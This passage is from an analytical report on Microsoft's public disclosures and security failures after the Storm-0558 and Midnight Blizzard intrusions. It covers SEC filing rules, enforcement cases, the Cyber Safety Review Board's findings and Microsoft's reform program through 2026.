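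That second answer is hard to assess from outside because Microsoft gave no figures and did not describe what customers had done or said. It is still quite plausible for a company worth trillions of dollars, since many organizations had few practical alternatives to its software and could be very unhappy without leaving.

In its reply, Microsoft told the staff that, when it filed the Form 8-K, it was "generally aware that a large volume of data had been accessed". In public that January, it had written of "a very small percentage" of email accounts and "some emails and attached documents". These statements can all be true, since a few executives' mailboxes can hold a great deal of email. But Microsoft told investors and customers about the small percentage without mentioning the large volume. A customer trying to guess whether its own messages had been taken would have found the volume more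 useful. Microsoft did say in the filing that it was still examining what the intruders had accessed.

Microsoft also said it had amended the filing in March partly to update earlier statements that investors, customers and others "may have been relying upon". This is a good reason to correct a statement, and it applied equally to the crash dump explanation, which Microsoft corrected only on March 12, four days after the amendment.

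SEC staff ended their review on October 10, 2024. In their closing letter, they raised no further questions and reminded Microsoft that it remained responsible for the accuracy of its disclosures, regardless of any action by the staff (SEC, 2024). They did not approve the filings or make a finding against them.

### Should a company file before it knows?

Hewlett Packard Enterprise also filed under Item 1.05, on January 24, 2024. It reported that it believed Midnight Blizzard had taken data from a small percentage of its mailboxes, starting in May 2023. The company wrote that the incident had had no material impact on its operations, and it had not determined that a material financial impact was likely. It had learned of the intrusion on December 12, 2023, so it filed 43 days after discovery, compared with Microsoft's seven. Many other companies made similar filings in the rule's first five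 months, according to Paul, Weiss' *SEC Staff Clarifies Form 8-K Reporting Requirements for Cyber Incidents* (2024).

Filing this way has several advantages. Investors hear early, and the company cannot use an unfinished investigation as an excuse for silence. Because the text is filed, the company has reason to check it carefully. Choosing Item 1.05 also invites readers and regulators to hold the company to the duty to amend. By its own account, Microsoft never decided that the incident was material. If so, the rule did not strictly require either the January filing or the March amendment, and Microsoft deserves some credit for making both.

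The objection is that if companies report both grave and trivial incidents under Item 1.05, "Material Cybersecurity Incidents", investors can't tell from the heading which ones are serious. In *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, a statement of May 21, 2024, Gerding (2024) asked companies to use a different item, such as Item 8.01, for incidents they had found immaterial or had not yet judged. Item 8.01 is optional, and companies can use it for any event they think shareholders would want to know about, as Jenner & Block's *The SEC’s Approach to Cybersecurity Disclosure Decisions* explains. If a company later finds the incident material, it has four business days to file again under Item 1.05.

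Gerding also addressed a case close to Microsoft's, in which an incident is so significant that a company judges it material before it can tell what the impact will be. He said such a company should file under Item 1.05, state that it has not determined the impact, and amend the filing when it has. Microsoft's filing would have fitted this description if the company had written that it considered the incident material. It never did, so under the staff's advice the filing belonged under Item 8.01. That advice came four months after Microsoft filed and has no legal force, and Gerding acknowledged that the text of Item 1.05 does not expressly forbid voluntary reports.

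Microsoft could have filed at the same time, under the same heading, and avoided the confusion by adding one sentence: "We have not decided whether this incident is material, and we are reporting it now because we may find that it is." Investors would have had the early warning and known how to read the heading.

Companies seem to have followed Gerding's advice. Five banking and financial associations, including SIFMA, which represents securities firms and asset managers, counted about 50 cyber-related reports under Item 8.01 between the statement and April 2026. They also found that reports under Item 1.05 fell by more than half from 2024 to 2025, according to SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). The totals alone cannot show whether companies were separating the two headings more clearly, as the staff wanted, or choosing the optional Item 8.01 because it commits them to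 less.

### Penalties for playing down an intrusion

The SEC has punished companies for minimizing state intrusions, though its best-known case failed. In October 2024, four technology companies settled with the SEC over what they told investors about Midnight Blizzard's 2020 attack through SolarWinds software, without admitting or denying the findings.

Unisys paid $4 million, the largest penalty, for describing the risk of a cyberattack as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions linked to SolarWinds, in which hackers had taken gigabytes of data. Avaya paid $1 million. It had reported that the intruder read a limited number of email messages, but left out at least 145 files in its cloud storage it knew the intruder had accessed. Check Point paid $995,000 for describing intrusions only in generic terms. Mimecast paid $990,000 for not disclosing what kind of code the hackers stole or how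 many encrypted credentials they accessed.

Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected, writing that the agency "needs to start treating companies subject to cyberattacks as victims of a crime", in a passage that SIFMA and the other associations quoted in 2026. A company can be the victim of a break-in and still mislead its shareholders about it. The commissioners' objection is stronger when regulators use facts from a long investigation to judge a statement a company made in the first few days.

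Avaya's case is the closest to Microsoft's January announcement, since both companies described the email theft as small while knowing more than they published. But Avaya left out a whole category of stolen material. No public evidence shows that Microsoft knew in January that the group had reached source code, and it reported that access in March. Microsoft's silence about the volume of stolen email is a weaker basis for a complaint, particularly because it had told investors it was still assessing what the group had taken.

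The SEC had sued SolarWinds itself, and its security chief Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It accused them of overstating the company's security before the attack and playing down the attack afterwards. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York, Paul Engelmayer, dismissed most of the case, including the claims about the company's Form 8-K reports after the attack, which he found relied on hindsight and speculation. He allowed fraud claims over a security statement on SolarWinds' website to continue. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025.

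Engelmayer's ruling helps companies that report early, because it suggests that a court will judge a first filing by what the company knew at the time and allow for how little time it had. It would have protected much of what Microsoft wrote in January 2024. It would not protect a company that learned its statement was false and left it in place, which is the harder problem with the crash dump post. The surviving claims also show that a statement on a website can support a fraud case even if the company never filed it with the SEC.

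SEC enforcement actions against public companies fell by 71% in the 2026 fiscal year (Randall, 2026, *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*). That figure covers violations of every kind, so it does not show how the agency would treat a misleading breach report today. Even so, a company deciding how much to admit would have less reason to fear a penalty than in 2024.

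### The rule in 2026

Item 1.05 is still in force, but banks want the SEC to repeal it. The five associations petitioned for this in May 2025 and asked again in April 2026, after the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, opened a review of its disclosure rules. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) had invited comments by April 13 on how to focus the rules on material information.

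The associations argue that four business days is too short during an ongoing attack. A public report may alert the hackers, attract others, and distract the people responding to the intrusion. Early filings also commit companies to facts that may turn out to be wrong, and shareholders' lawyers and insurers can then use the errors against them. Some criminals have threatened to report their victims to the SEC unless they pay a ransom. The associations want companies to rely on Item 8.01 and the general rules instead. If the SEC keeps Item 1.05, they want it to confirm that predictions about an incident's scope and impact get the same legal protection as other forward-looking statements.

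The SEC had answered several of these points in 2023. It had removed from the required disclosure the technical details most likely to help attackers, and it thought investors' need for timely information justified the remaining risk. Delay can also harm investors, because insiders or the hackers themselves can trade on news of a breach before others hear of it. The associations' strongest point is that early disclosures can contain errors, and the Midnight Blizzard filings are a useful example. Microsoft reported within a week, labeled its account preliminary, and amended it when it learned more. As far as the public evidence shows, nothing in the text it filed in January turned out to be false. The rule had not required Microsoft to make the statement that later became outdated.

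By early December 2026 the SEC did not appear to have proposed any change to Item 1.05, though it had moved against other disclosure requirements. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *SEC’s Recission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that the SEC published a proposal in June to withdraw its climate rules, and WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) describes a November proposal to overhaul reporting on executive pay. If the SEC repeals Item 1.05, companies could still report early, as Microsoft did, but they would no longer have a fixed deadline for reporting incidents they judge material or a specific duty to fill in what the first report left out.

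## The review board's report of spring 2024

The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated why Storm-0558 had succeeded, whereas the SEC was concerned with what Microsoft had told its investors. In its report, which the Department of Homeland Security published on April 2, 2024, the board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and needed an overhaul. The board could not order Microsoft to change anything, so its influence depended on convincing customers, Congress and Microsoft itself.

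### An investigator without subpoena power

The White House created the board by executive order in May 2021, after the discovery of the SolarWinds operation. Under the order, the secretary of homeland security must convene the board when the president asks or when an attack is serious enough for the government to set up a joint response group, and may convene it at any other time. Its members must include federal officials and people from private security or software companies. One member from each group must fill the two posts of chair and deputy chair.

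The new board was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, but it had far fewer resources. ProPublica reported in July 2024 that it had 15 unpaid members, eight from government and seven from the private sector. It had no full-time staff, no dedicated funding and no power to subpoena evidence. A president can't grant subpoena power or allocate money by executive order. Homeland Security proposed a bill in 2023 to provide both, but a year later nobody in Congress had sponsored it. Barnabi reports in *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump* that President Donald Trump dismissed the members in January 2025.

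The board's first two reviews covered a flaw in the widely used software Log4j and the criminal hacking group Lapsus$. Critics found the reviews' advice rather basic. The security executive Tarah Wheeler told senators in January 2024 that a board working this way might have responded to a plane crash by advising pilots not to fly into the ground, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024).

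Twelve people took part in the Microsoft review, eight of them federal officials. Robert Silvers, an under secretary at Homeland Security, chaired it. Heather Adkins, a Google executive and the usual deputy chair, stepped aside, as did two other private members. Dmitri Alperovitch, chairman of the policy organization Silverado Policy Accelerator, served as deputy chair in her place. The other three private members who took part came from Truist Bank, Verizon and the Center for Internet Security.

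Twenty organizations gave the board evidence voluntarily. They included victims such as the State and Commerce Departments, investigators such as the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, security companies such as Wiz, and the cloud providers Amazon, Google, Oracle and Microsoft.

The board thanked Microsoft for its "full cooperation" and believed the company had answered every question as well as it could. But Microsoft had cited attorney-client privilege when the board asked about the company's plans to correct the September post. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, overlooked that refusal in June 2024 when he testified, according to the U.S. House hearing record, that the company had "provided everything that the CSRB asked for".

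The board had no subpoena power, so it saw what Microsoft chose to share. With a subpoena, it might have obtained drafts of the post and internal messages about it, although a subpoena does not generally override privilege. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Wheeler pointed out in *On the Cyber Safety Review Board* (Schneier on Security, 2024) that nobody outside Microsoft knows what it held back, and that the next company might cooperate less. At the June hearing, Representative Andrew Garbarino asked Smith whether companies would still volunteer information after seeing how the board had treated Microsoft, and Smith said he didn't know.

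### The seven grounds

The board gave seven grounds for calling Microsoft's security culture inadequate:

1. Microsoft made a series of avoidable errors that allowed the intrusion to succeed.
2. It did not notice that someone had stolen a signing key, and learned of the problem from a customer.
3. Other cloud providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked.
4. In 2021 it let an employee of a newly acquired company connect a laptop to its network without noticing that hackers had compromised it.
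5. It did not correct its inaccurate public statements about the intrusion in good time.
6. Midnight Blizzard got into its corporate email, source code and internal systems.
7. National security, the economy and public health depend on its products, so it must meet the highest standards of security, accountability and transparency.

The board judged Microsoft's failings by a standard that reflected the company's importance, and it might have been milder toward a smaller company that made the same mistakes. This seems fair, because a stolen signing key does more harm when it can open more people's accounts.

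### From separate failures to a culture

The board argued that Microsoft had missed several chances to stop the intrusion. It wrote that the 2016 key would not have worked in 2023 if Microsoft had continued to rotate keys by hand, finished automating the process, or set up alerts for old keys. If Microsoft had kept consumer keys from opening work accounts, the hackers could not have read official email at the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other organization. If Microsoft had checked for tokens that its own systems would not have produced, it would probably have stopped or detected the intrusion without a customer's help.

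Separating consumer keys from work accounts would clearly have protected the government's mailboxes from this key. An alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and Microsoft already knew that the key was due for retirement in March 2021. Detecting forged tokens would have depended on how well the hackers imitated real ones. Some providers put proprietary data in their tokens to make forgeries stand out, but the board acknowledged that an attacker might notice the data and copy it.

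The board wrote that any one of Microsoft's failings "might be understandable", but that together they pointed to a failure of governance and culture. One problem with this inference is that investigators will find a series of failures after almost any serious breach, even at a careful company, because an intruder must get past every layer of defense to succeed. The end of manual rotation, the unfinished automation and the missing alerts also all involved the same old consumer system, so they are weaker evidence about the whole company than three unrelated lapses would be.

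The board's case is stronger where the failures came from different parts of Microsoft. The team that ran the consumer keys had little to do with the developers who left out a check in the mail system, or with the people who vetted devices at acquired companies. A company of Microsoft's size will always have some neglected systems, but its signing keys should not have been among them. The board noted that hackers had targeted login systems in the attacks on Google in 2009 and RSA in 2011, so Microsoft had plenty of warning.

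Microsoft also chose deliberately to stop rotating keys, which makes the decision better evidence than an oversight would be. After manual rotation caused an outage in 2021, the company stopped it to avoid another and accepted the risk of keeping old keys. It then didn't prioritize the automated replacement enough to finish it. The board called this a "troubling" example of how the company made decisions.

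The board published little direct evidence of how people at Microsoft weighed security against other work. It wrote that the company's culture "deprioritized" investment in security, but gave no figures for spending or staffing. Some such evidence came from ProPublica, which reported after the board had finished that Microsoft had long known about a flaw that the SolarWinds hackers later used, and had refused to address it. Microsoft did not dispute the whistleblower's account, but said that protecting customers was always its highest priority.

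At the June hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner read from an article about the same whistleblower. The article reported that product managers had little reason to fix security flaws quickly because their pay depended on releasing new products and features. Smith told the committee that Microsoft had relied too heavily on its security experts and had not done enough to make security part of everyone's job. The company later made security part of performance reviews, according to Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024). This supports the board's diagnosis, though the board reached it without such evidence.

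### Safeguards at Google, Amazon and Oracle

The board found that other providers had responded to the 2009 attacks by redesigning their login systems, each in its own way. This partly rebuts the objection about hindsight, because it shows what was possible before the Storm-0558 intrusion.

| Provider | Safeguards | Effect on a thief with a signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Records tokens when it issues them and checks them against the record, as far as possible. Rotates keys automatically where it can | A forged token fails the check, and a stolen key soon goes out of use |
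| Amazon Web Services | Gives each user or role unique keys and derives narrower signing keys from them. Each signature authorizes one specific action | One stolen key cannot open every customer's account |
| Oracle | Requires each customer to have its own key pair, which signs every request | A stolen key exposes one customer |
| Microsoft's consumer system | Used one key to sign tokens for all consumer accounts, and accepted tokens it had not issued | The key opened any consumer account and, because of the flaw, work accounts as well |

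Microsoft also used bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The board recommended tying each token to a particular request or session so that a thief could not reuse it elsewhere. This would not necessarily have stopped Storm-0558, which could make its own tokens, but it might have saved investigators some time. They spent days looking for stolen tokens because such tokens would have worked on Microsoft's system.

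The comparison has limits. The board cited its meetings with Google, Amazon and Oracle as the source for its account of their current safeguards, and it did not report testing them. The services also differ, since a company signing requests to Amazon's cloud has different needs from a person logging in to personal email, or using a Microsoft account to log in to an outside website. The board acknowledged that a provider cannot check tokens against its own records when an outside service accepts them, and that traditional hardware security modules may not work at every scale.

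The board drew its list of recommended practices from different major providers. Each practice was feasible, since at least one provider used it, but the board did not claim that any provider used them all. Microsoft's rivals might also have fallen short of the complete list.

Microsoft was still at fault for the age of the 2016 key, since it had already automated key rotation in its enterprise login system.

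### Is a late correction evidence about security?

Microsoft left the September post uncorrected for 188 days, and the board counted this as evidence about the company's security culture. The board did not explain the connection, but a plausible explanation is that security depends on employees reporting mistakes and managers acting on those reports, even when this is embarrassing. Microsoft knew by November 2023 that it had misinformed customers about a stolen key, but it did not correct the post for months. Customers might reasonably wonder how it handled bad news that nobody outside the company knew about.

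This evidence is weaker if a company with a good security culture would have behaved the same way, and legal caution could have caused the same delay. *Future-proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (Hamin, Herr and colleagues, 2024) observes that compromised companies must manage their legal exposure, reputation and shareholders. CyberScoop reports that Wheeler said a legal department once told her to "shut up" while she was trying to investigate an incident. She also told senators that many of the most important accounts of cyber incidents are "legally vetted corporate publications".

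Microsoft's behavior fits this explanation well. It cited privilege, called the errors "not material", and wanted to wait for the end of the investigation. In October 2023, shortly before Microsoft told the board about the error, the SEC had sued SolarWinds and its security chief over their public statements, and company lawyers would have had that case in mind.

But the same case was also a reason to correct the post quickly, since a false statement becomes harder to defend once the company knows it is false. Caution also does not explain why Microsoft presented a guess as a finding in September. Microsoft amended its account of Midnight Blizzard after 49 days, having reported the intrusion under a securities heading that carries a duty to amend. Lawyers can speed up or delay a correction, depending on where the company sees the greater legal risk.

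Microsoft's security staff may also have thought the error was unimportant. Smith later testified that they believed the correction gave nobody anything useful to act on, which suggests that some of them held this view. This would reflect worse on Microsoft's security culture than legal caution would, because it would mean the experts had misjudged what customers needed to assess their own risk.

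Legal caution and culture overlap as explanations, because executives decide how much weight to give their lawyers' advice. If Microsoft's lawyers recommended waiting, someone still had to decide that avoiding legal trouble mattered more than telling customers the truth promptly.

Microsoft's delay in correcting its September post is good evidence about its candor but weaker evidence about how well it protected its systems, since a company with excellent engineers can still have overcautious lawyers. It is also hard to know whether Microsoft was unusually slow, because the board compared its technical safeguards with those of its rivals but not how quickly they correct their mistakes. The finding that Microsoft was not open enough with its customers depends much more on the post than the finding about security culture does, because the engineering failures support the latter even without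 the post.

### What the board asked cloud providers to disclose

The board made 25 recommendations, four of which, numbers 14 to 17, deal with openness:

- **Report state intrusions.** Cloud providers based in the US should tell the government about every suspected attack by a foreign state on their infrastructure or corporate systems, even when no law requires it.
- **Say what is unknown.** From the start of an investigation, they should tell agencies, customers and others what they do not know as well as what they do.
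- **Correct errors promptly.** They should fix significant factual mistakes in their public or customer statements as they discover them.
- **Publish cloud flaws.** They should list all known vulnerabilities in the public catalog, including those that customers do not have to patch.

Under these rules, Microsoft would have contacted CISA sooner in 2023 and stated in its first post that it did not know how the hackers had got the key. It would have corrected the crash dump explanation that autumn. It would also have added a catalog entry for the flaw that let a consumer key open work mailboxes, where customers comparing providers could have found it.

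Customers already struggle to keep up with the flaws they have to patch, and publishing every cloud flaw would make this harder unless they could filter out entries that require no action. The board recognized that the vulnerability catalog would need changes to suit cloud services and asked providers to work on them with its operators.

The recommendations were voluntary, but the board suggested ways to pressure providers to follow them. CISA and the White House budget office could use government contracts to require providers to report intrusions by state actors. CISA could also check each year which security practices the major providers were following and publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer. The board did not propose a similar check on whether providers corrected their public statements.

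### Security before features

The board also advised Microsoft's leaders to consider prioritizing security work over new features in its cloud and other products until security had improved substantially. It wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a reform plan with specific dates and to hold managers at every level accountable for carrying it out.

The board pointed out that Microsoft had once set itself a similar rule. In January 2002 Bill Gates, the company's co-founder, wrote to all employees that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". The board concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos".

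Gates's 2002 memo is an effective standard for judging Microsoft because it is the company's own. It is weaker evidence that Microsoft's practices later declined, because it shows what Gates wanted and not what employees did. The board offered no evidence of how closely Microsoft followed Gates's rule in the years after 2002. According to the board, the consumer login system was more than 20 years old, so its design dates from around the time of the memo or earlier. Microsoft's later failure to modernize that system is consistent with a drift away from Gates's rule, but it could also mean that this part of the company had never followed it.

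### Objections to the report

Security professionals broadly praised the board's work, according to TechTarget's *Infosec professionals praise CSRB report on Microsoft breach*. Schneier and Wheeler thought the report much better than the board's first two but complained that it offered no baseline for how often companies should rotate their keys. This is not quite right, because the board gave monthly rotation as an example and asked NIST, the US standards agency, to update its catalog of security controls. But it did not explain why a month was the right interval, so other companies still had little basis for choosing one.

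Smith accepted responsibility for every issue in the report, but he objected to the board's membership. The Record reported that he told the House committee it was "probably a mistake" to appoint people who worked for competitors of the company under review. Later in the hearing, Magaziner corrected remarks by a committee member from Georgia and said that Microsoft's competitors had been recused from the findings, the final report and the recommendations. Homeland Security told ProPublica that members must step aside when a review examines their employer's products or those of its competitors.

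Recusal kept Microsoft's rivals out of the deliberations, but Google, Amazon and Oracle, which stood to gain if Microsoft looked worse, still gave the board evidence about their own safeguards. Rivals were also quick to use the report. Axios' *Government board pins China hack on Microsoft's 'inadequate' cybersecurity strategies* (2024) quotes an executive at the security company Trellix, who responded to the report by calling for government customers to be free to choose the best technologies.

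Microsoft's rivals had an interest in the outcome, so their claims needed checking, but that was no reason to ignore them. The board could hardly have learned what was feasible for a large cloud provider without asking others. More importantly, the most damaging facts came from Microsoft. The board cited its meetings with the company as its source for the halt in key rotation, the missing alerts, the faulty software library and the compromised laptop.

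Trey Herr, a cybersecurity researcher, told senators that a board whose members had no possible conflicts of interest would know too little about the systems it investigated. He proposed a core of full-time members and a way to replace any members who had to step aside. Wheeler wanted an independent agency with full-time investigators and subpoena power. She thought the existing board, which had to depend on voluntary evidence, should not have that power because its industry members might appear to be using it against competitors.

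Schneier and Wheeler also criticized the number of anonymous sources. Of the report's 179 footnotes, 45, or about a quarter, contain only the word "Anonymized", so readers cannot check them. They wrote that if the board had promised anonymity in exchange for information, it should have explained this more clearly. The anonymous notes support some important claims, including that the intrusion may have begun before May 15 and that the hackers may have taken other keys. They matter less to the verdict on Microsoft's culture, for which the board usually named its source.

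The board's use of Midnight Blizzard is easier to criticize. The board counted that intrusion against Microsoft, as a sign that the company had not yet fixed its weaknesses, although it was outside the scope of the review. For its account of what happened, the board cited only two of Microsoft's public posts and a government advisory that attributes the group to Russia. The hackers also got in only about five months after Microsoft discovered the theft of the 2016 key, which is little time to reform a company of its size.

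The board could have made a better argument by citing the technical guidance that Microsoft published on January 25. The guidance described an old test application that still had elevated access to the corporate environment. Like the 2016 key, the application was old and powerful, and Microsoft should have retired or restricted it. This similarity supports the board's view of the company more directly than the fact of a second breach does.

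The board never examined the SolarWinds attack, a more awkward omission because Biden's order had made that attack the subject of the board's first review. Silvers told ProPublica that others had already studied the attack closely and that the board wanted to work where there was more to learn. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, at first found that the board had not carried out the order. After Homeland Security objected, the office accepted as substitutes the board's Log4j report, which mentions SolarWinds only once outside its footnotes, and a White House review that is not public.

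Senator Ron Wyden suspected that the board had avoided reviewing the SolarWinds attack because it would have had to document serious negligence by the government. He also thought that real oversight might have prevented the 2023 intrusion. Homeland Security replied that the two attacks were quite different and that a SolarWinds review would not necessarily have uncovered the gaps the board found later. It is hard to say who is right. A review might never have examined an old key in Microsoft's consumer system. But the SolarWinds hackers had also abused Microsoft's login systems, as Hamin and colleagues point out, so investigators would have had reason to ask how the company protected its keys.

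To show that Microsoft had ignored warnings, the board cited attacks on Google in 2009 and RSA in 2011. It did not mention SolarWinds, which was much more recent and involved Microsoft's own products. The omission weakens the board's argument about Microsoft's culture but not its findings about Storm-0558.

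## Microsoft's response and its record from 2024 to 2026

On June 13, 2024, ten weeks after the Cyber Safety Review Board's report came out, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified about it before the House Committee on Homeland Security. In his written statement, *Microsoft’s Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection* (2024), Smith accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised and apologized to the people affected. He said Microsoft was acting on all 16 board recommendations that applied to it and on 18 further objectives of its own.

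### How Smith answered the committee

Representative Clay Higgins asked why Microsoft had taken six months to correct the crash dump post. Smith said this part of the board's report had surprised him most, and that he had asked his staff the same question. He said they told him that only a hypothesis about the cause had changed and that customers could not have used the new information. Higgins would not accept this as "thoroughly honest". Smith replied that he had said the same thing inside the company.

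Representative Eric Swalwell then asked what Microsoft would do differently. Smith said the company had updated the post four times, which was "at least one time too few", and that the lesson was to communicate more.

That was a real concession, but Microsoft treated the problem as a shortage of updates. The board had complained that Microsoft left a statement on its website after learning it was inaccurate, and Microsoft did not correct it before March 12, 2024. Microsoft also had not presented the key's presence in the dump as a hypothesis in September 2023.

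Later in the hearing, Smith made a similar mistake. Asked how long the hackers had been inside Microsoft's systems, he said he thought they had acquired the 2016 key in 2021 and stored it until they were ready to use it. He presented the storage as his opinion but the 2021 theft as fact, although Microsoft had told the board it had no direct evidence of the theft. The mistake matters less than one in a published post because he was speaking without notes on a side issue.

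Smith was also less willing to accept one of the board's findings than his statement implied. The board had faulted Microsoft for learning of the stolen key from a customer. When Representative Bennie Thompson raised this, Smith said "that's the way it should work", because no single organization can see everything. Thompson answered that finding the culprits was what the government paid Microsoft for. Smith was right that defenders have to share what they see, but the forged tokens were signed with a key that Microsoft's systems should no longer have been using, and Microsoft was well placed to look for such tokens.

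At the end, Thompson asked for several commitments. Smith promised that Microsoft would be open with customers about flaws in its products, including cloud products, and about its investigations, including the root cause, as long as the details would not help adversaries. That condition is reasonable, but Microsoft decides when it applies.

### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft had started its main reform program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, while the board was still investigating. It expanded the program after the Midnight Blizzard intrusion and again after the board's report. In May 2024 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees that if they had to choose between security and another priority, they should "do security", even if that delayed new features or ended support for old systems.

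Several of the measures Smith described match particular failures in the Storm-0558 case:

- Microsoft was moving the signing keys of both its consumer and enterprise login systems into hardware security modules and automating their rotation. This addresses both the theft and the age of the 2016 key.
- It was adopting common login libraries, so that product teams would no longer have to add missing checks themselves, as the mail developers had failed to do.
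- It was putting proprietary data into its tokens and looking for that data wherever its services validated them, so that forgeries would stand out.
- It was appointing a deputy security chief to oversee the companies it acquired. Hackers had reached its network in 2021 through an engineer from one of them.

Representative Troy Carter asked why Microsoft had taken so long to give customers the kind of logs the State Department had paid extra for. Smith said he wished the company had moved faster, and that it had focused on the cost of keeping the logs. He said Microsoft would now keep six months of logs for customers on all three tiers of its enterprise service and provide them at no extra charge.

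In May 2024, Microsoft set a goal of keeping its own security logs for at least two years. That would have helped in 2023, but not enough to settle the matter. When Microsoft discovered the forged tokens on June 26, 2023, two years of logs would have reached back only to late June 2021. The group was in Microsoft's network from April to August 2021, so the logs would have missed the first half of its stay, including the month of the supposed crash.

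### Pay, features and 34,000 engineers

The day before the hearing, Microsoft's directors tied part of the bonuses of its 16 most senior executives to security. From July 2024, one-third of the individual performance element would depend only on their cybersecurity work. An outside party would also assess the company's progress and report to Nadella and the directors' pay committee. Smith did not offer to publish that assessment.

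Representative Seth Magaziner asked how large the individual element was. Smith guessed 15 to 20% of executives' cash pay, and much less if stock was included. If so, security would determine about 5 to 7% of an executive's cash pay and a smaller share of the total. Magaziner also pointed out that security failures can take years to surface, and that a cash bonus is hard to recover by then. For example, if the key used by Storm-0558 did leak in 2021, executives would have collected two years of bonuses before anyone at Microsoft knew.

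Smith said the individual element was more than enough to get people's attention, and that people at Microsoft like to get good grades. Microsoft now also requires every employee to discuss security with a manager twice a year, and the answers count toward pay. This broader change may have more effect.

Microsoft's best-known figure for the initiative is the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers, about 15% of the 225,924 employees Smith cited. Most were existing staff with new assignments, since the company had added only 1,600 security engineers that year and planned another 800 positions. By April 2025 Microsoft was reporting 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. This figure measures effort and doesn't show how much the work achieved.

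Microsoft also calls its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, an article on the technology site Thurrott, rejected that claim because Microsoft had not halted development of its core software, as it did for its security drive in 2002. The board had advised Microsoft to consider putting security work ahead of new features. When Representative Laurel Lee asked about this, Smith said that other work "may have slowed down or stopped" but that he knew of no change to revenue projections. He did not name any delayed products.

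In May 2024, the same month it promised to put security above all else, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves images of the user's screen. It changed the feature in June after security experts objected, which shows how hard the promise was to keep. Smith presented the changes, such as leaving Recall off unless the user turns it on, as an example of the new culture, but the example would have been stronger if Microsoft had made the feature safe before announcing it.

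### What the progress figures can establish

In its latest progress report, the fourth, from July 2026, Microsoft says that phishing-resistant login now protects 99.97% of user-device pairs. It says it has also removed 1.4 million unused applications and cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources. The company reports adding over 100 ways of detecting attacks, for a total of more than 350, and says that over 99% of full-time employees have completed security training.

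The first two are directly relevant to Midnight Blizzard, which entered through a test account without a second login step and then took over a forgotten test application. Microsoft's announcement does not explain whether a test account, which has no employee behind it, counts as a user. If it does not, the figure could be 100% and such an account could still be unprotected. Even the remaining 0.03% may matter. If each of the employees Smith counted had one device, it would be about 68 pairs, and Midnight Blizzard needed only one account. The 1.4 million applications are an impressive number, but they are also a sign of how much neglected software Microsoft had been running. Customers would learn more from the number still waiting for review.

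Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) states on its summary page that three objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress. The page does not give the total number of objectives, so readers cannot tell from it whether others have fallen behind. In 2024 Smith spoke of 34 categories of work.

The board had also asked for a public plan with specific dates. Smith told Representative Robert Menendez that Microsoft would publish deadlines, then added that it would have to work out with CISA how much detail was safe. The only future deadline in the July 2026 announcement is 2029, for moving critical products to encryption that can resist quantum computers. That work is useful but has little to do with why Storm-0558 succeeded.

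Outsiders can check some of the changes better than others:

| Failure in 2023 | Microsoft's measure | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| An old key still worked | Automatic rotation | Changes in Microsoft's public lists of keys, which Wiz compared with archived copies in 2023 |
| Someone stole the private key | Storage in hardware modules | Very little, since the systems are closed |
| Forged tokens went unnoticed | Proprietary data in tokens | Almost nothing, because the method depends on secrecy |
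| Most victims lacked useful logs | Six months of logs at no extra charge | Customers can look in their own accounts |
| Customers could not look up the cloud flaw | Public identifiers for critical flaws | The published entries, but not any that Microsoft leaves out |
| A false explanation stayed online | A promise to communicate more | Microsoft's conduct after later incidents |

Some outsiders have had a closer view. Smith invited CISA to Microsoft's headquarters for a detailed technical briefing on behalf of the board. But a briefing by the company is weaker than an inspection, and customers have no published findings from it.

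Microsoft's leaders said in a September 2026 review, *Accountability, oversight and AI* (Geller, 2026), that the overhaul was producing results. They are in the best position to know, but they are assessing their own company. Since the program began, Charlie Bell, the longtime head of security, has moved to a role in engineering quality and Hayete Gallot has replaced him, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Overhauls Security Leadership as AI Expands Enterprise Attack Surface*.

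### Fewer measures on candor

On June 27, 2024, two weeks after the hearing, Microsoft announced that it would publish identifiers in the public vulnerability catalog for critical flaws in its cloud services, even when customers had nothing to install. An identifier lets customers and researchers refer to a flaw, count it and compare it with others long after the provider has fixed it.

Microsoft's promise to publish entries for critical vulnerabilities is the clearest change it made in response to the board's criticism of its openness, but the board had asked for entries on all known vulnerabilities. Microsoft also assigns the severity ratings itself. A flaw like the one that let attackers use a consumer key to open work mailboxes should now get an entry if Microsoft rates it critical.

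Microsoft has also improved some of its warnings. In 2023, victims of Storm-0558 mistook genuine notices for spam. By July 2026, Microsoft was using Defender, its security product, to show organizations its notices about state hackers. Security teams are more likely to trust notices that appear there. This does not help people who have only personal accounts. For them, Smith endorsed the board's idea of an official phone alert, like the Amber Alerts for missing children. That would need support from Congress and cooperation from phone companies.

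The May 2024 expansion also included an objective to make Microsoft's public messages about security more accurate, open and prompt. Of the objectives, this one is the most relevant to the crash dump problem. Microsoft gives no figure for it in the July 2026 announcement, although it could easily publish, for example, how many incident posts it had corrected and how long each correction took.

### A warning before SolarWinds

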